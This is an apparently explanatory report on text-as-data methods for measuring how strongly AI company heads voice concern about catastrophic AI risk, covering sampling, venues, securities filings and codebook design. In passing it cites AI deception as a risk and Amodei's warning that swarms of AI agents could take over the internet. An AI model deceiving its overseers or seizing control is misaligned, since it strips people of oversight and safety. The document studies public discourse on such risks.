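# Text-as-Data and LLM-Assisted Content Analysis of Executive Statements on AI Risk

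## What coding executives' statements on AI risk involves

In the social sciences, coding a text means labeling parts of it under written rules, so that anyone can count the labels and compare texts. Political scientists have long coded party manifestos and parliamentary speeches. Statements by the heads of AI companies are a newer source of material. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI have all said publicly that AI could go catastrophically wrong, whether through mass deaths, loss of human control or society-wide disruption. They have said so in essays, interviews and Senate testimony, and Musk has said so to a jury.

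People who follow these statements mostly want to know whether one company head voices more concern than another, or whether one has changed tone. Altman is the usual example of a change. In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared the two remarks in late 2025 and concluded that Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings".

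Altman may have changed how strongly he speaks about AI risk, but two quotations can't show it, because whoever picks them already knows how they will look together. The earlier remark was about a worst case, and the later one comes from an essay titled "The Gentle Singularity", so some of the difference may come from the occasion. To answer the question convincingly, a researcher needs a fair sample of what Altman said in both years and in similar settings, and must set the rules for judging strength before reading it.

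### From statements to scores

Coding executives' statements on AI risk is a form of text-as-data research, in which researchers treat documents as observations and count, classify or scale them by a stated procedure. They collect the texts, define what to look for, code the texts, and check that separate coders agree. They then turn the labels into a scale and validate the result against other evidence.

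Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, applied most of this chain to companies. They examined which AI risks 200 of the world's largest listed firms acknowledge in public. Web searches returned 13,999 results. After screening these and adding annual reports and some further finds, they had 539 documents. Under their written rules, a passage acknowledged a risk if the company recognised that the risk existed or mattered, whether or not it described a response. General remarks about privacy with no link to AI did not count, nor did shareholder proposals that the company had merely reprinted. A set of such rules for labelling text is called a codebook.

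The coding unit is the piece of text that receives one label. Saeri and colleagues used passages of up to 2,000 characters around a keyword, joining passages that lay close together, and ended up with 7,085 of them. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of the annual reports that American companies file with the securities regulator, used single sentences, starting with 495 and keeping 444 after removing headings and empty mentions such as "we use AI". The choice matters a good deal for executives' statements, which often put a warning next to a reassurance. Coding by sentence gives the two opposite labels, but a long passage containing both gets only one, so the coder has to decide whether to label it as a warning or a reassurance.

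Saeri and colleagues used an LLM coder, a large language model prompted to apply a codebook. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decided whether each passage acknowledged any risk, chose among 24 types of risk, and copied the words that supported its choice. To check the model's coding, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. The model agreed with the human coders more closely than they agreed with one another about whether a passage acknowledged any risk. A human reviewer made the final decision for every company and every risk.

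The study reports only percentages. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A study of executives would also need to place each speaker on a scale from less to more concerned, while adjusting for how much each one talks. It would need some outside check as well. Saeri and colleagues emailed companies and invited them to correct the record; 173 messages arrived and 16 companies replied. This low response rate suggests that the same approach may not work well with chief executives' press offices.

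### Salience, sentiment, stance and concern

"Talking about AI risk" can refer to several properties of a text, which a codebook has to distinguish. Salience is how much of a speaker's text is about AI risk, whatever position it takes. Sentiment is how positive or negative the tone is. Stance is the position a text takes on a stated proposition, such as "advanced AI could cause a catastrophe". Expressed concern is how serious the speaker says catastrophic AI risk is.

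The evidence sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report that grades AI companies on safety, contain good test cases. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said at a 2025 summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". He expressed no concern about catastrophe, and if the remark takes a stance on the subject, it is dismissive. But a keyword count would score it as risk talk, and a tone dictionary might well mark it as negative. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, repeatedly raises existential risk in interviews to call it ill defined or a distraction. His statements therefore give the topic high salience while expressing almost no concern about it.

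An executive's stance depends on the exact proposition being coded. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that worry about AI and bioweapons makes sense, but in the same interview he put deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks". Coding both statements under a single "AI risk" label would misrepresent his position. Numerical estimates are also hard to compare. Amodei puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes at roughly 25%, according to the Index, and Musk in 2024 gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad". These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the two men, because nobody has established that they were estimating the same event, and the figures are more than a year apart.

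### What a score can stand for

A score based on an executive's statements might represent what the executive said, how strongly they said it, or what they believe. Text gives direct access only to the words. For example, whether Musk told senators in 2023 that there was some chance AI "will kill us all" is a matter of record, barring transcription errors.

The line between recording a statement and interpreting it is not entirely sharp. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the supporting argument relied on at least one premise that the guest never stated. The models filled in these premises by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. This is a reasonable way to reconstruct an argument, but it involves interpretation, so coders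 should mark which premises were stated and which were inferred.

Coding the strength of a warning takes judgement, because coders must decide how much a "could" or an "if" weakens it, and careful coders will sometimes disagree. But all the evidence they need is in the text, so a good codebook and a check on agreement between coders can make the measurement reasonably reliable.

Executives with different beliefs can make the same statement. An executive may warn of catastrophe out of fear, to attract worried researchers, or to encourage regulation that suits the company. An executive may sound calm out of confidence or on legal advice. Mensch openly accuses some large companies of exaggerating existential risk to win rules that would lock out smaller competitors. He runs a smaller competitor, so his own remarks invite the same suspicion. Coding more statements cannot show whether those companies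 or Mensch believe what they say.

Saeri and colleagues note that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it as a token gesture. Koçak and colleagues limit their claims to expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. Surveys do not easily solve this problem, since people's survey answers can differ from their texts.

A company's conduct also doesn't show whether its executives believe what they say. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that leaders' public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how the companies behave commercially and towards legislation. This is a good reason not to infer company practice from a chief executive's speeches. It is much weaker evidence about sincerity, because someone can believe a warning and still act against it under competitive pressure. "Expressed concern" is therefore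 the right name for what a careful study can measure.

### The AI Safety Index

The nearest thing to existing practice is the Index's Extreme-Risk Transparency and Engagement indicator. It covers how far companies and their leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause catastrophic harm and communicate about it proactively and with evidence. The criteria are frequency, specificity and prominence. Blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements count as evidence, but technical papers, model documentation and formal safety frameworks do not, since other indicators cover them.

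The Future of Life Institute gives a short verdict on each of nine companies, usually followed by quotations with links. The last column below shows the company's grade for the whole domain that includes the indicator.

| Company | Verdict on communication | Examples of the evidence | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the most consistent and proactive | Amodei's 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" | B+ |
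| OpenAI | Sometimes discusses extreme risk; Altman slightly more optimistic over time | Altman's Senate testimony, blog posts and a 2026 summit speech | B- |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders discuss it regularly, Google's do not | Interviews with Hassabis; Pichai in Paris | B- |
| Meta | Historically muted, with more emphasis since a 2025 change of leadership | Zuckerberg on a podcast; a paper co-written by Alexandr Wang | D+ |
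| xAI | Company silent; Musk has a record of warnings | Remarks from 2014 to a 2026 trial | D |
| Z.ai | Company silent; leaders more engaged | Chief executive's signature on a call to prohibit superintelligence | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Company and leaders rarely engage | None quoted | D |
| DeepSeek | Researchers and policy staff engage a little more | A researcher's conference remarks on jobs and society | D- |
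| Mistral | Company rarely mentions it; chief executive dismisses it | Interviews with Mensch | D- |

The leaders' statements are one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain and receive no separate score. Other indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and whether it signed the European Union's code of practice. Seven outside experts received the evidence sheets on 3 June 2026, and those assigned to a domain gave each company one letter grade for it. The institute set no weights, so each expert decided how much the statements should matter. The institute then averaged the experts' letters into a domain grade and the six domain grades into an overall grade.

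xAI shows why that matters. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and has repeated the warning for over a decade, yet xAI has the same domain grade as Alibaba Cloud, whose leaders hardly touch the subject. The Index is not wrong here. It grades companies on openness, and xAI is weak on much of the rest. But anyone who took the letter as a measure of a leader's expressed concern would be badly misled.

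The sheets are a useful starting collection, but they also show why a codebook is needed. Frequency is a criterion, yet the entries include no counts of warnings or of the statements searched to find them. The definition excludes formal safety frameworks, but Meta's entry opens with its updated framework and Anthropic's discusses the weakening of its own.

Meta's apparent change of tone partly reflects a change of staff. The Future of Life Institute's sheet from late 2025 quoted Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, calling existential concerns "complete B.S." LeCun left that November, and the 2026 sheet drops his remarks and quotes a warning that Wang co-wrote before he joined the company. Studying individual speakers would avoid mistaking a change of staff for a change of tone. The 2026 evidence also ends before Amodei's and Altman's statements of September 2026.

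### Close reading

Researchers can also study this material without scoring it. De, Lima and Zou (2026) asked in *What is Safety?* how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic construct the idea of safety in their public documents. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and analysed the top 25 results for each company, 75 documents in all. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes certain arrangements of power look natural.

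De and colleagues also used a codebook, which the first author drafted from a random subset of the documents. Two authors refined it over repeated rounds in which each separately coded five documents per company, and the first author then coded the whole corpus alone. Relying on a single coder would be a serious weakness in a text-as-data study, where the labels are the result, but De and colleagues use the labels to organise an interpretation, which they describe as situated and not generalisable.

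The study found patterns that most scoring schemes would miss. The companies describe responsibility for safety as shared with users, governments and civil society, but leave it vague who would be accountable for actual harm. They welcome regulation but ask for it to be "surgical". They compare AI with nuclear power stations and aircraft, which makes the risks sound serious but also suggests that competent operators can control them. A coder who labels such a passage "acknowledges serious risk" would be correct, but would leave out most of what the passage does, including this reassurance.

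Close reading cannot show whether Amodei voices more concern than Altman, or whether either has shifted since 2023. De and colleagues did not try to answer these questions. They studied official company texts, left out individually authored commentary, and named quantitative text analysis as a useful complement. The two approaches are best combined when writing the codebook. Someone who has read De and colleagues' section on metaphors will know to write a rule for the nuclear comparison before coding starts.

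### The missing study

Each of the quantitative studies covers part of the subject. Saeri and colleagues sampled listed companies, so OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are absent. They also left out most of what executives say, because they included interviews and speeches only if a company had published them as its official position.

Koçak and colleagues come closer to coding executives' statements, since they code individual speakers, including Altman. Their models labelled 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. Of the 209 on existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. But the study aimed to find where arguments diverge, and it assigns attitudes to conclusions without placing people on a scale. The models also worked from machine-written summaries of each guest's remarks, which could easily have dropped hedges. The models came from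 DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the one from OpenAI, Altman's company, determined the final result at each automated step in coding his remarks.

No published study appears to have placed the heads of the leading AI companies on a common scale of expressed concern by these methods.

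## Collecting the statements

To measure how often an executive warns about AI, a researcher needs to know the total number of statements the warnings are drawn from. Before reading for risk, the researcher therefore decides whose words to study, which years and venues to include, and what counts as one statement. The sampling frame is the list of all texts that fit those decisions, and the sample is a random draw from that list.

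### Executives and years

Researchers should select executives by the office they hold. Starting from people known for their views on AI risk will produce a sample of people who talk about it a lot. A rule such as "the head of every company in the AI Safety Index" also includes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who rarely speaks in public, and researchers can report how little he says as one of their findings.

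Saeri and colleagues used a rule of this kind for companies. They ranked listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025, took the top 100, and drew another 100 at random from ranks 101 to 1,000. Anyone can repeat this procedure, though the companies it selects will change. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026), so the same rule could now select it.

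The choice of first year can create or hide a trend. A collection of executives' remarks in Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, includes Altman's 2015 statement that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Statements from almost any later year seem mild in comparison. Researchers should choose the period for reasons independent of the statements themselves. Starting in 2023 is defensible, for example, because it was the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

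### Comparing venues

Venues differ in their audience, in how much help executives have, and in the penalties for getting something wrong. The table describes what is usual in the United States.

| Venue | Main audience | Preparation | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays and blog posts | Public, staff, policymakers | Heavy; staff often help to draft | Modest, but greater once a company has listed shares |
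| Podcasts and interviews | The host's followers | Briefing beforehand, mostly unscripted answers | As for essays |
| Testimony | Legislators or a court, and the press | Written opening, rehearsed answers | High; knowingly false statements can be a crime |
| Earnings calls | Investors and analysts | Scripted opening, then live questions | High; securities fraud law applies |
| Social media posts | Followers and journalists | Anything from none to legal review | Varies; the securities regulator sued Musk over 2018 posts about Tesla |
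| Securities filings | Investors and regulators | Lawyers and executives draft over months | Very high; investors can sue over false or misleading text |

Because of these differences, executives can seem to have changed their views when only the venue has changed. Altman gave his "lights out" answer in January 2023, when someone at a question-and-answer session asked for his worst case. That May, he answered a similar question under oath before senators and did not mention extinction. In November he told an interviewer that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". Obsolete presents the sequence as a change in his message as OpenAI came closer to profitability. That may be right, but the January answer described a worst case and the November remark was a forecast, and a witness under oath has reasons for caution that a guest on a stage lacks.

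Suppose, for example, that an executive warns of catastrophe in 50% of podcasts and 10% of earnings calls every year. If the first year's sample has eight podcasts and two calls, 42% of the documents contain a warning. If the second year's has two podcasts and eight calls, the figure drops to 18%. Calculating the rate within each venue and combining the rates with the same weights every year corrects for this. With equal weights, the combined rate is 30% in both years.

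Fixed weights hide some changes in an executive's public behaviour. If an executive stops accepting invitations from hosts who ask about extinction, the adjusted rate will not show that change, so the researcher should publish the mix of venues for each year alongside it.

### Interviewers and ghostwriters

Much of what executives say about catastrophe is in response to questions. In February 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, about AI going wrong in a way that meant "lights out for humanity". He replied that runaway AI, if it happened, would be "a real problem". In June WIRED asked him whether superintelligence was coming, and he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people in all areas). Because the first question was about a disaster and the second was about whether superintelligence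 was coming, the two answers don't by themselves show that Nadella became less worried over those four months.

Amodei's case is harder. In October 2023 he gave a podcast host a 10–25% chance of civilisational catastrophe. In November 2024, when an interviewer asked for his current figure, he said he had never liked the term "p(doom)" (probability of doom) and talked about measuring risks without slowing economic progress. Obsolete describes this as a change of emphasis, which seems fair. A coder should record his answer as a refusal to give an estimate, not as a lower estimate.

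Editing can also obscure what a speaker said. In a 2023 broadcast, Pichai said the downside of AI was humanity losing control of its technology, and the presenter's voice-over then narrowed this to disinformation and fake images. Viewers could not tell whether Pichai had gone on to say that himself. Researchers should therefore keep the question with each answer, note whether the speaker or the interviewer raised the subject, and use the unedited recording where one exists.

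Speechwriters, communications staff and lawyers draft much of what executives read out or sign. An executive who signs a warning has still expressed it, so it belongs in a study of expressed concern. Ghostwriting is a bigger problem when researchers study fine differences in wording, because a new speechwriter can change how often an executive hedges. If researchers mark each document as unscripted, scripted or jointly written, they can check whether a trend also appears in the unscripted material.

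### What counts as one statement

It helps to separate the document from the coding unit. A document is one occasion on which an executive addresses an audience, such as an interview, a hearing or an essay. The coding unit can be a sentence within it, provided coders also see the surrounding text. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, a study of company filings and AI incidents, gave coders each sentence that named AI and the sentences before and after it. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, included two paragraphs on either side. Spoken answers may need the wider window because speakers digress.

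The collection should exclude reported speech. For example, Obsolete relays accounts that the Google co-founder Larry Page dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as sentimental. Those accounts may be accurate, but they are other people's recollections of a private conversation. Joint letters are public statements, but every signatory signs the same text, so they show little beyond who signed and who didn't.

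### Quotation lists and sampling frames

In late 2024, Lovely collected statements to test some critics' claim that large technology companies promote fear of extinction to hype their products or put off regulation. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* argues that, if the claim were true, the heads of those companies should be among the loudest voices warning of extinction. The collection concentrates on Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Google, whose leaders' views Lovely thought the press had underreported, and also covers Anthropic and OpenAI. He found that, among current heads of the largest technology companies, only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Most of the others dismissed the idea or talked about benefits.

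Quotations are good evidence against the claim that these executives are all spreading alarm, because finding several prominent executives doing the opposite is enough to refute it. Quotations are poor evidence of how often executives say any particular thing, because remarks were chosen for the list based on their content. Readers sent in some of the entries, including Amodei's reply about p(doom), and people send in remarks they find striking.

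Suppose 5% of an executive's answers about AI are warnings, and a collector records half of the warnings but only 1% of the other answers. From 1,000 answers, the collector would record 25 warnings and nine or ten other remarks, so warnings would make up about 72% of the list. Lovely's list also includes striking dismissals, so it is biased toward both extremes. It leaves out the unremarkable statements in between, which exaggerates both the differences between executives and the changes in what each one says.

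The essay does include cases where executives said nothing about extinction. Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, praised generative AI in a 2024 letter to shareholders without mentioning it. Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction on television, called for regulation but did not answer the question. A proper sample would ordinarily include texts like these, but calculating a rate from them requires knowing how many other letters and interviews there were.

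Saeri and colleagues included an annual report from each of their 200 companies, whether or not the report mentioned AI risk. They could therefore report that 32% of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk, and estimate 62% for the largest 1,000. The estimate needs weights because each company drawn from the lower ranks represents nine. It implies that about 65% of those smaller companies acknowledged no AI risk. Pooling all 200 companies without weights would have given roughly 49%.

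A quotation list can still be used to test the frame. Saeri and colleagues first gathered known relevant documents from ten varied companies, then chose the search terms that found most of them. Researchers studying executives can likewise check how many of Lovely's public items their frame contains. If the 2023 Pichai broadcast is missing, the search has probably overlooked other television interviews too.

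### Securities filings

Annual reports provide a nearly complete sampling frame, since every listed American company has to file one. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, published in August 2025, covers over 30,000 annual reports on Form 10-K from more than 7,000 companies for the years 2020 to 2024. The researchers searched for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot" and found 50,700 distinct sentences about AI. They checked 385 random matches, and only two had nothing to do with AI. They did not measure how many relevant sentences the search missed.

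One study of 10-K filings counted a sentence about AI as a risk disclosure if it appeared in the legally required Risk Factors section. The share of companies mentioning AI in that section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Classifying sentences by section works reasonably well for 10-Ks, but it can't be applied to podcasts, which have no Risk Factors section.

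The researchers read filings from three groups more closely: 20 companies chosen at random, the 10 largest technology companies, and 20 companies that had just begun to mention AI as a risk but not as part of their business. Legal and competitive risks received the most attention, averaging 11 and 8 sentences per filing, compared with 5 for risks to society. Nothing in the sample dealt with dangerous capabilities. The large technology companies tended to blame misuse by third parties for harm to society. The researchers drew the groups from sentences they had already extracted, so the results show what companies say when they raise AI risk, whereas the 43% comes from the full set of filings.

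Company filings are a poor guide to concern about catastrophe because they are shaped by legal duty. American companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to other people counts only if it might cost the company money. Allmendinger and colleagues matched filings to 1,901 AI incidents by type of risk. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents where a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of incidents involving damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

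The duty also encourages long lists of warnings. Companies can be sued for leaving out a risk, but an unnecessary warning does them almost no harm. Earlier research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' cybersecurity disclosures were once associated with later breaches. The association weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011 and companies began disclosing the risk regardless of their exposure. AI disclosures may be following the same pattern, since the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

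Jaworski and Sutton found that 41.2% of UK listed companies' 2025 annual reports mentioned AI risk, but only 4.3% treated it substantively, meaning that they described a specific mechanism together with concrete controls or targets. Their example of boilerplate is a sentence warning that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business. A rising count of such sentences is very little evidence of concern about AI risk.

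### Anthropic's share prospectus

The filing closest to this subject is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits before first selling shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic, 15,600 for Meta's offering and 50,400 for Quantinuum. Quantinuum is a quantum computing company, so length alone does not indicate concern about AI. Researchers should divide counts of risk sentences by the length of the text.

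Anthropic reports a worry about extinction in its filing without quite asserting it. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central sentence, which says that "concerns have been raised" inside the company and elsewhere that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills called the risk factors the wildest in the history of such offerings. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, however, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that existential risk appears briefly and only in the passive voice, and that the company is playing down the danger. Both judgements are reasonable, because Mills compared the text with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz judged it against the danger he thinks AI poses.

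Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, cited Amodei's 10–25% estimate alongside the filing and described it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. In October 2023, however, Amodei had given it as the chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which included conflict between nations and a society unable to cope. A sample built from press reports would have contained the narrower and more alarming version, so the plan below uses the original statements.

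The prospectus should not count towards Amodei's own score. Its cover lists two outside law firms, and before it appeared, Semafor had asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* how the lawyers would word the risk of ending civilisation. A careless search would also misclassify some of the risks it lists. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported a warning that the company's stance on safety could bring political or regulatory retaliation. That passage mentions AI safety and risk together but describes a danger to Anthropic.

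A share offering can affect an executive's other statements too, because American law restricts publicity while a company prepares to sell shares. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft filing in June in a few sentences, under a rule that limits what such a notice may contain. Amodei still warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet, as Ortutay recounts. Even so, the researcher should mark June to November 2026 in the data and check whether results change without those months.

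### A worked sampling plan

The sample covers ten people, the heads of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index and Pichai, whose company owns Google DeepMind. If one of them is replaced, the successor's statements form a new series. The period runs from January 2023 to a fixed date in late 2026. For each person, the researcher lists every public appearance and signed text, searching by name and type of venue and never by words such as "extinction". The researcher then selects a set number at random from each venue.

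| Venue | Documents per executive per year | Most the plan can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and podcasts | 4 | 160 |
| Talks and panels | 2 | 80 |
| Essays, blog posts and signed letters | 2 | 80 |
| Social media, in random sets of 25 posts | 2 | 80 |
| Earnings calls, for about four of the ten | 2 | 32 |
| Testimony | All | About 20 |

This gives at most about 450 documents. Some cells will be empty, and the researcher should leave them that way, because replacing Liang's missing podcasts with essays would bring back the venue problem. Securities filings go into a separate file for companies. Collecting from a single source, such as OpenAI's website or Lex Fridman's podcast, makes the setting more consistent but can't represent an executive's whole public record.

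Two people should build the list of appearances separately, which gives a rough check on completeness. If one finds 60 interviews, the other 50, and 40 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75. Together they have found 70, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both searchers will find the famous interviews and miss the same obscure ones.

The researcher draws 25 sentences at random from the AI passages in each document, or uses the 25 posts in a social media set, which gives about 11,300 units for measuring salience. Restricting the draw to AI passages keeps Musk's remarks about rockets from lowering his salience figure. A document with no AI passages stays in the data and is recorded as having none. A second draw takes up to ten more sentences per document that deal with catastrophic risk. If a third of the documents contain such sentences,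 with eight on average, this adds about 1,200 units for measuring expressed concern. The salience figures exclude the second draw because the researcher chose those sentences for their subject.

Adding documents increases the effective sample size more than adding sentences from the same documents, because sentences from one interview resemble one another. The usual correction divides the total number of sentences by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sentences per document and ρ measures how alike they are. With 25 sentences per document and an assumed ρ of 0.1, each document counts as about seven independent sentences. A pilot study should replace the assumed ρ with a measured value.

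The first four venues provide up to 40 documents per executive. If 30% of an executive's 40 documents contain a warning of catastrophe, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and two executives need to differ by about 20 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. For one executive in one year, with ten documents, the margin is 28 points. The sample can therefore be used to compare executives over the whole period, but only the largest changes from year to year will be detectable. To find out whether Altman's statements changed between 2023 and 2025, the researcher should collect all of them from both years.

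Duplicates need a rule because one interview may exist as a video, a transcript and a dozen clips. Researchers should keep only the earliest complete version, but count a warning repeated at a new event as a new statement. Jaworski and Sutton's 2025 data contained 1,561 reports from 884 companies because some companies filed several copies. These copies barely changed the share mentioning AI risk that year, but in the partial data for 2026, 66.4% of reports and 72.0% of companies mentioned it. Revised documents also need version numbers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted that Anthropic's amended prospectus contained new text on AI safety. Only the new text should be added as new units.

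Researchers should prefer official transcripts, use automatic ones only as a last resort, and check every sentence about catastrophic risk against the recording, because omitting "not" reverses a statement and omitting "might" strengthens it. The transcript of Nadella's CBS interview in Obsolete refers to "Stephen Hawkins", and only the recording can show whether the interviewer or the transcriber made the mistake.

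Researchers should keep Chinese and French statements in the original language alongside a translation, because hedges are hard to translate accurately. The Chinese word *kěnéng*, for example, can correspond to "possibly" or "probably", and the translator's choice could change where a speaker falls on the scale. A bilingual coder should code a random sample of these statements from the original, without seeing the translation, so that the researcher can measure how much the codes differ.

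The researcher should save a dated copy of every document on the day of collection. The software company Humanloop published a summary of a conversation in which Altman reportedly said it would be a mistake to regulate existing models. Humanloop later replaced it with a notice that OpenAI had asked for its removal, and the text survives only in web archives. The summary would not qualify for this sample because a third party wrote it, but an executive's own posts can also disappear. A post deleted after the sample is drawn stays in the sample, with a note of the date it disappeared.

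## Writing a codebook for hedged statements

Once researchers have a sample of statements, coders need written rules for labelling them. Political scientists have done this longest, with party programmes, and the usual model is the Manifesto Project, which academics started in 1979. Its method works well on plain promises, but executives' remarks about catastrophe are often conditional, second-hand or partly retracted, so coders need to record more about each one.

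### How the Manifesto Project codes a programme

In *Manifesto Coding Instructions*, Volkens (2002) set out the procedure for the project's paid coders, who first split a party's programme into quasi-sentences, pieces of text that each make one point. "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" makes two points, so it counts as two quasi-sentences. One sentence about unemployment in the 1983 programme of Britain's Liberal/SDP Alliance splits into seven.

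The coder then gives each quasi-sentence one of 56 categories. The seven pieces of the unemployment sentence fall into six of them, including "Productivity" and "Law and Order". If no category seems to fit, the coder rereads the definitions before entering 000. If two fit, the coder follows tie-breaking rules, such as preferring a specific policy to a general economic goal. New coders take a test before they start, and they write down every decision that the handbook doesn't cover.

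Researchers then calculate each category's share of the programme and treat the shares as measures of the party's positions. Some categories come in opposed pairs. The Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025), for example, has one code for favourable mentions of countries with which the party's own country has a special relationship, and another for negative mentions. Many categories, such as "Environmental Protection", have no opposite, on the reasoning that parties seldom attack popular goals and a party that cares little about the environment writes about something else. If one party gives 12% of its programme to environmental protection and a rival gives 2%, researchers treat the first as greener. Formulas can combine such shares into a left–right score.

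### What carries over to executives

Splitting text into claims also works well for executive statements. In a single sentence of his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said what a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to do, put a dollar figure on the damage, and added that the damage would grow without better safeguards. A coder who could give that sentence only one label would lose most of its content. Researchers who have sampled whole sentences can split just the ones about catastrophic risk and keep the sentence number with each claim. They should still measure salience by counting sentences, so that long-winded speakers don't appear to talk about risk more.

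The project's ban on guesswork also applies to executive statements. Volkens tells coders to record only what is stated and not to infer where it might lead. This matters even more with executives, because coders usually know their reputations. A coder who expects Musk to sound alarmed and Zuckerberg to sound calm will tend to code their statements that way.

Interviews, unlike party programmes, need a rule for handling the interviewer's words. *The Utility of Traditional Techniques*, a study of populism in Croatia, instructs coders to code the politician's words, not the journalist's. Coders of executive interviews should also read the question, because an answer like "yes, I do" is unclear without it. They should not attribute the interviewer's wording to the executive unless the executive accepts it in the answer. The Croatian study treated each interview as one unit, which would be too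 coarse here because an executive can warn and reassure several times in one interview.

Reading emphasis as position does not carry over from election programmes to executives' statements. Volkens gives four reasons for using election programmes: they cover a wide range of topics, party conventions usually ratify them, they speak for the whole party, and they appear before every election. Company heads issue no equivalent document. What executives talk about depends heavily on who interviews them, and some raise catastrophic risk only to dismiss it. The handbook tells coders to skip party leaders' introductory remarks because these are not authoritative statements of the party, whereas a study of executives relies almost entirely on such personal remarks.

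The rule of one category per unit also fails. "There's a 10% chance of disaster, so we need regulation" takes a position, gives a probability and calls for regulation. The Manifesto Project itself makes an exception for European-level policies that affect a country's own affairs, which get two codes. Executives' statements usually need more than one code, so coders should fill in several fields for each claim.

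### Five fields

| Field | What coders record | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Whether the claim is about AI causing mass deaths, loss of human control or society-wide breakdown | Named; unspecified; no |
| Position | The speaker's stance on the proposition "advanced AI could cause a catastrophe" | Affirms; minimises; denies; takes no position |
| Stated probability | Any number the speaker gives for the chance of a catastrophe | Low and high figures, the event, the deadline; otherwise blank |
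| Commitment | How firmly the speaker stands behind the claim | Firm; qualified; distanced |
| Action called for | What the speaker wants done, and by whom | For or against: regulation, outside checks, slowing, stopping; or none |

Coders fill in the position, probability and commitment fields only for claims about catastrophic risk. They fill in the action field for any claim about AI policy, because executives often warn in one sentence and make their request in another.

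The value "unspecified" covers claims that AI could turn out very badly but that don't say how. Executives often make such claims. Counting them as warnings of catastrophe would exaggerate executives' concern, and excluding them would understate it, so researchers should report results both ways. To qualify, a claim must describe a bad outcome. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". One coder might mark this as unspecified catastrophe because the essay it comes from is almost entirely about catastrophe. Another might mark it "no" because people can come through a rite of passage unharmed. The correct code is "no" because the sentence doesn't describe a bad outcome, although other sentences in the essay will move Amodei's score in the other direction.

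Speakers minimise a risk when they accept that it exists but call it small, distant or manageable. Zuckerberg's phrase "longer-term theoretical risks" is an example, whereas LeCun's "complete B.S." is a denial.

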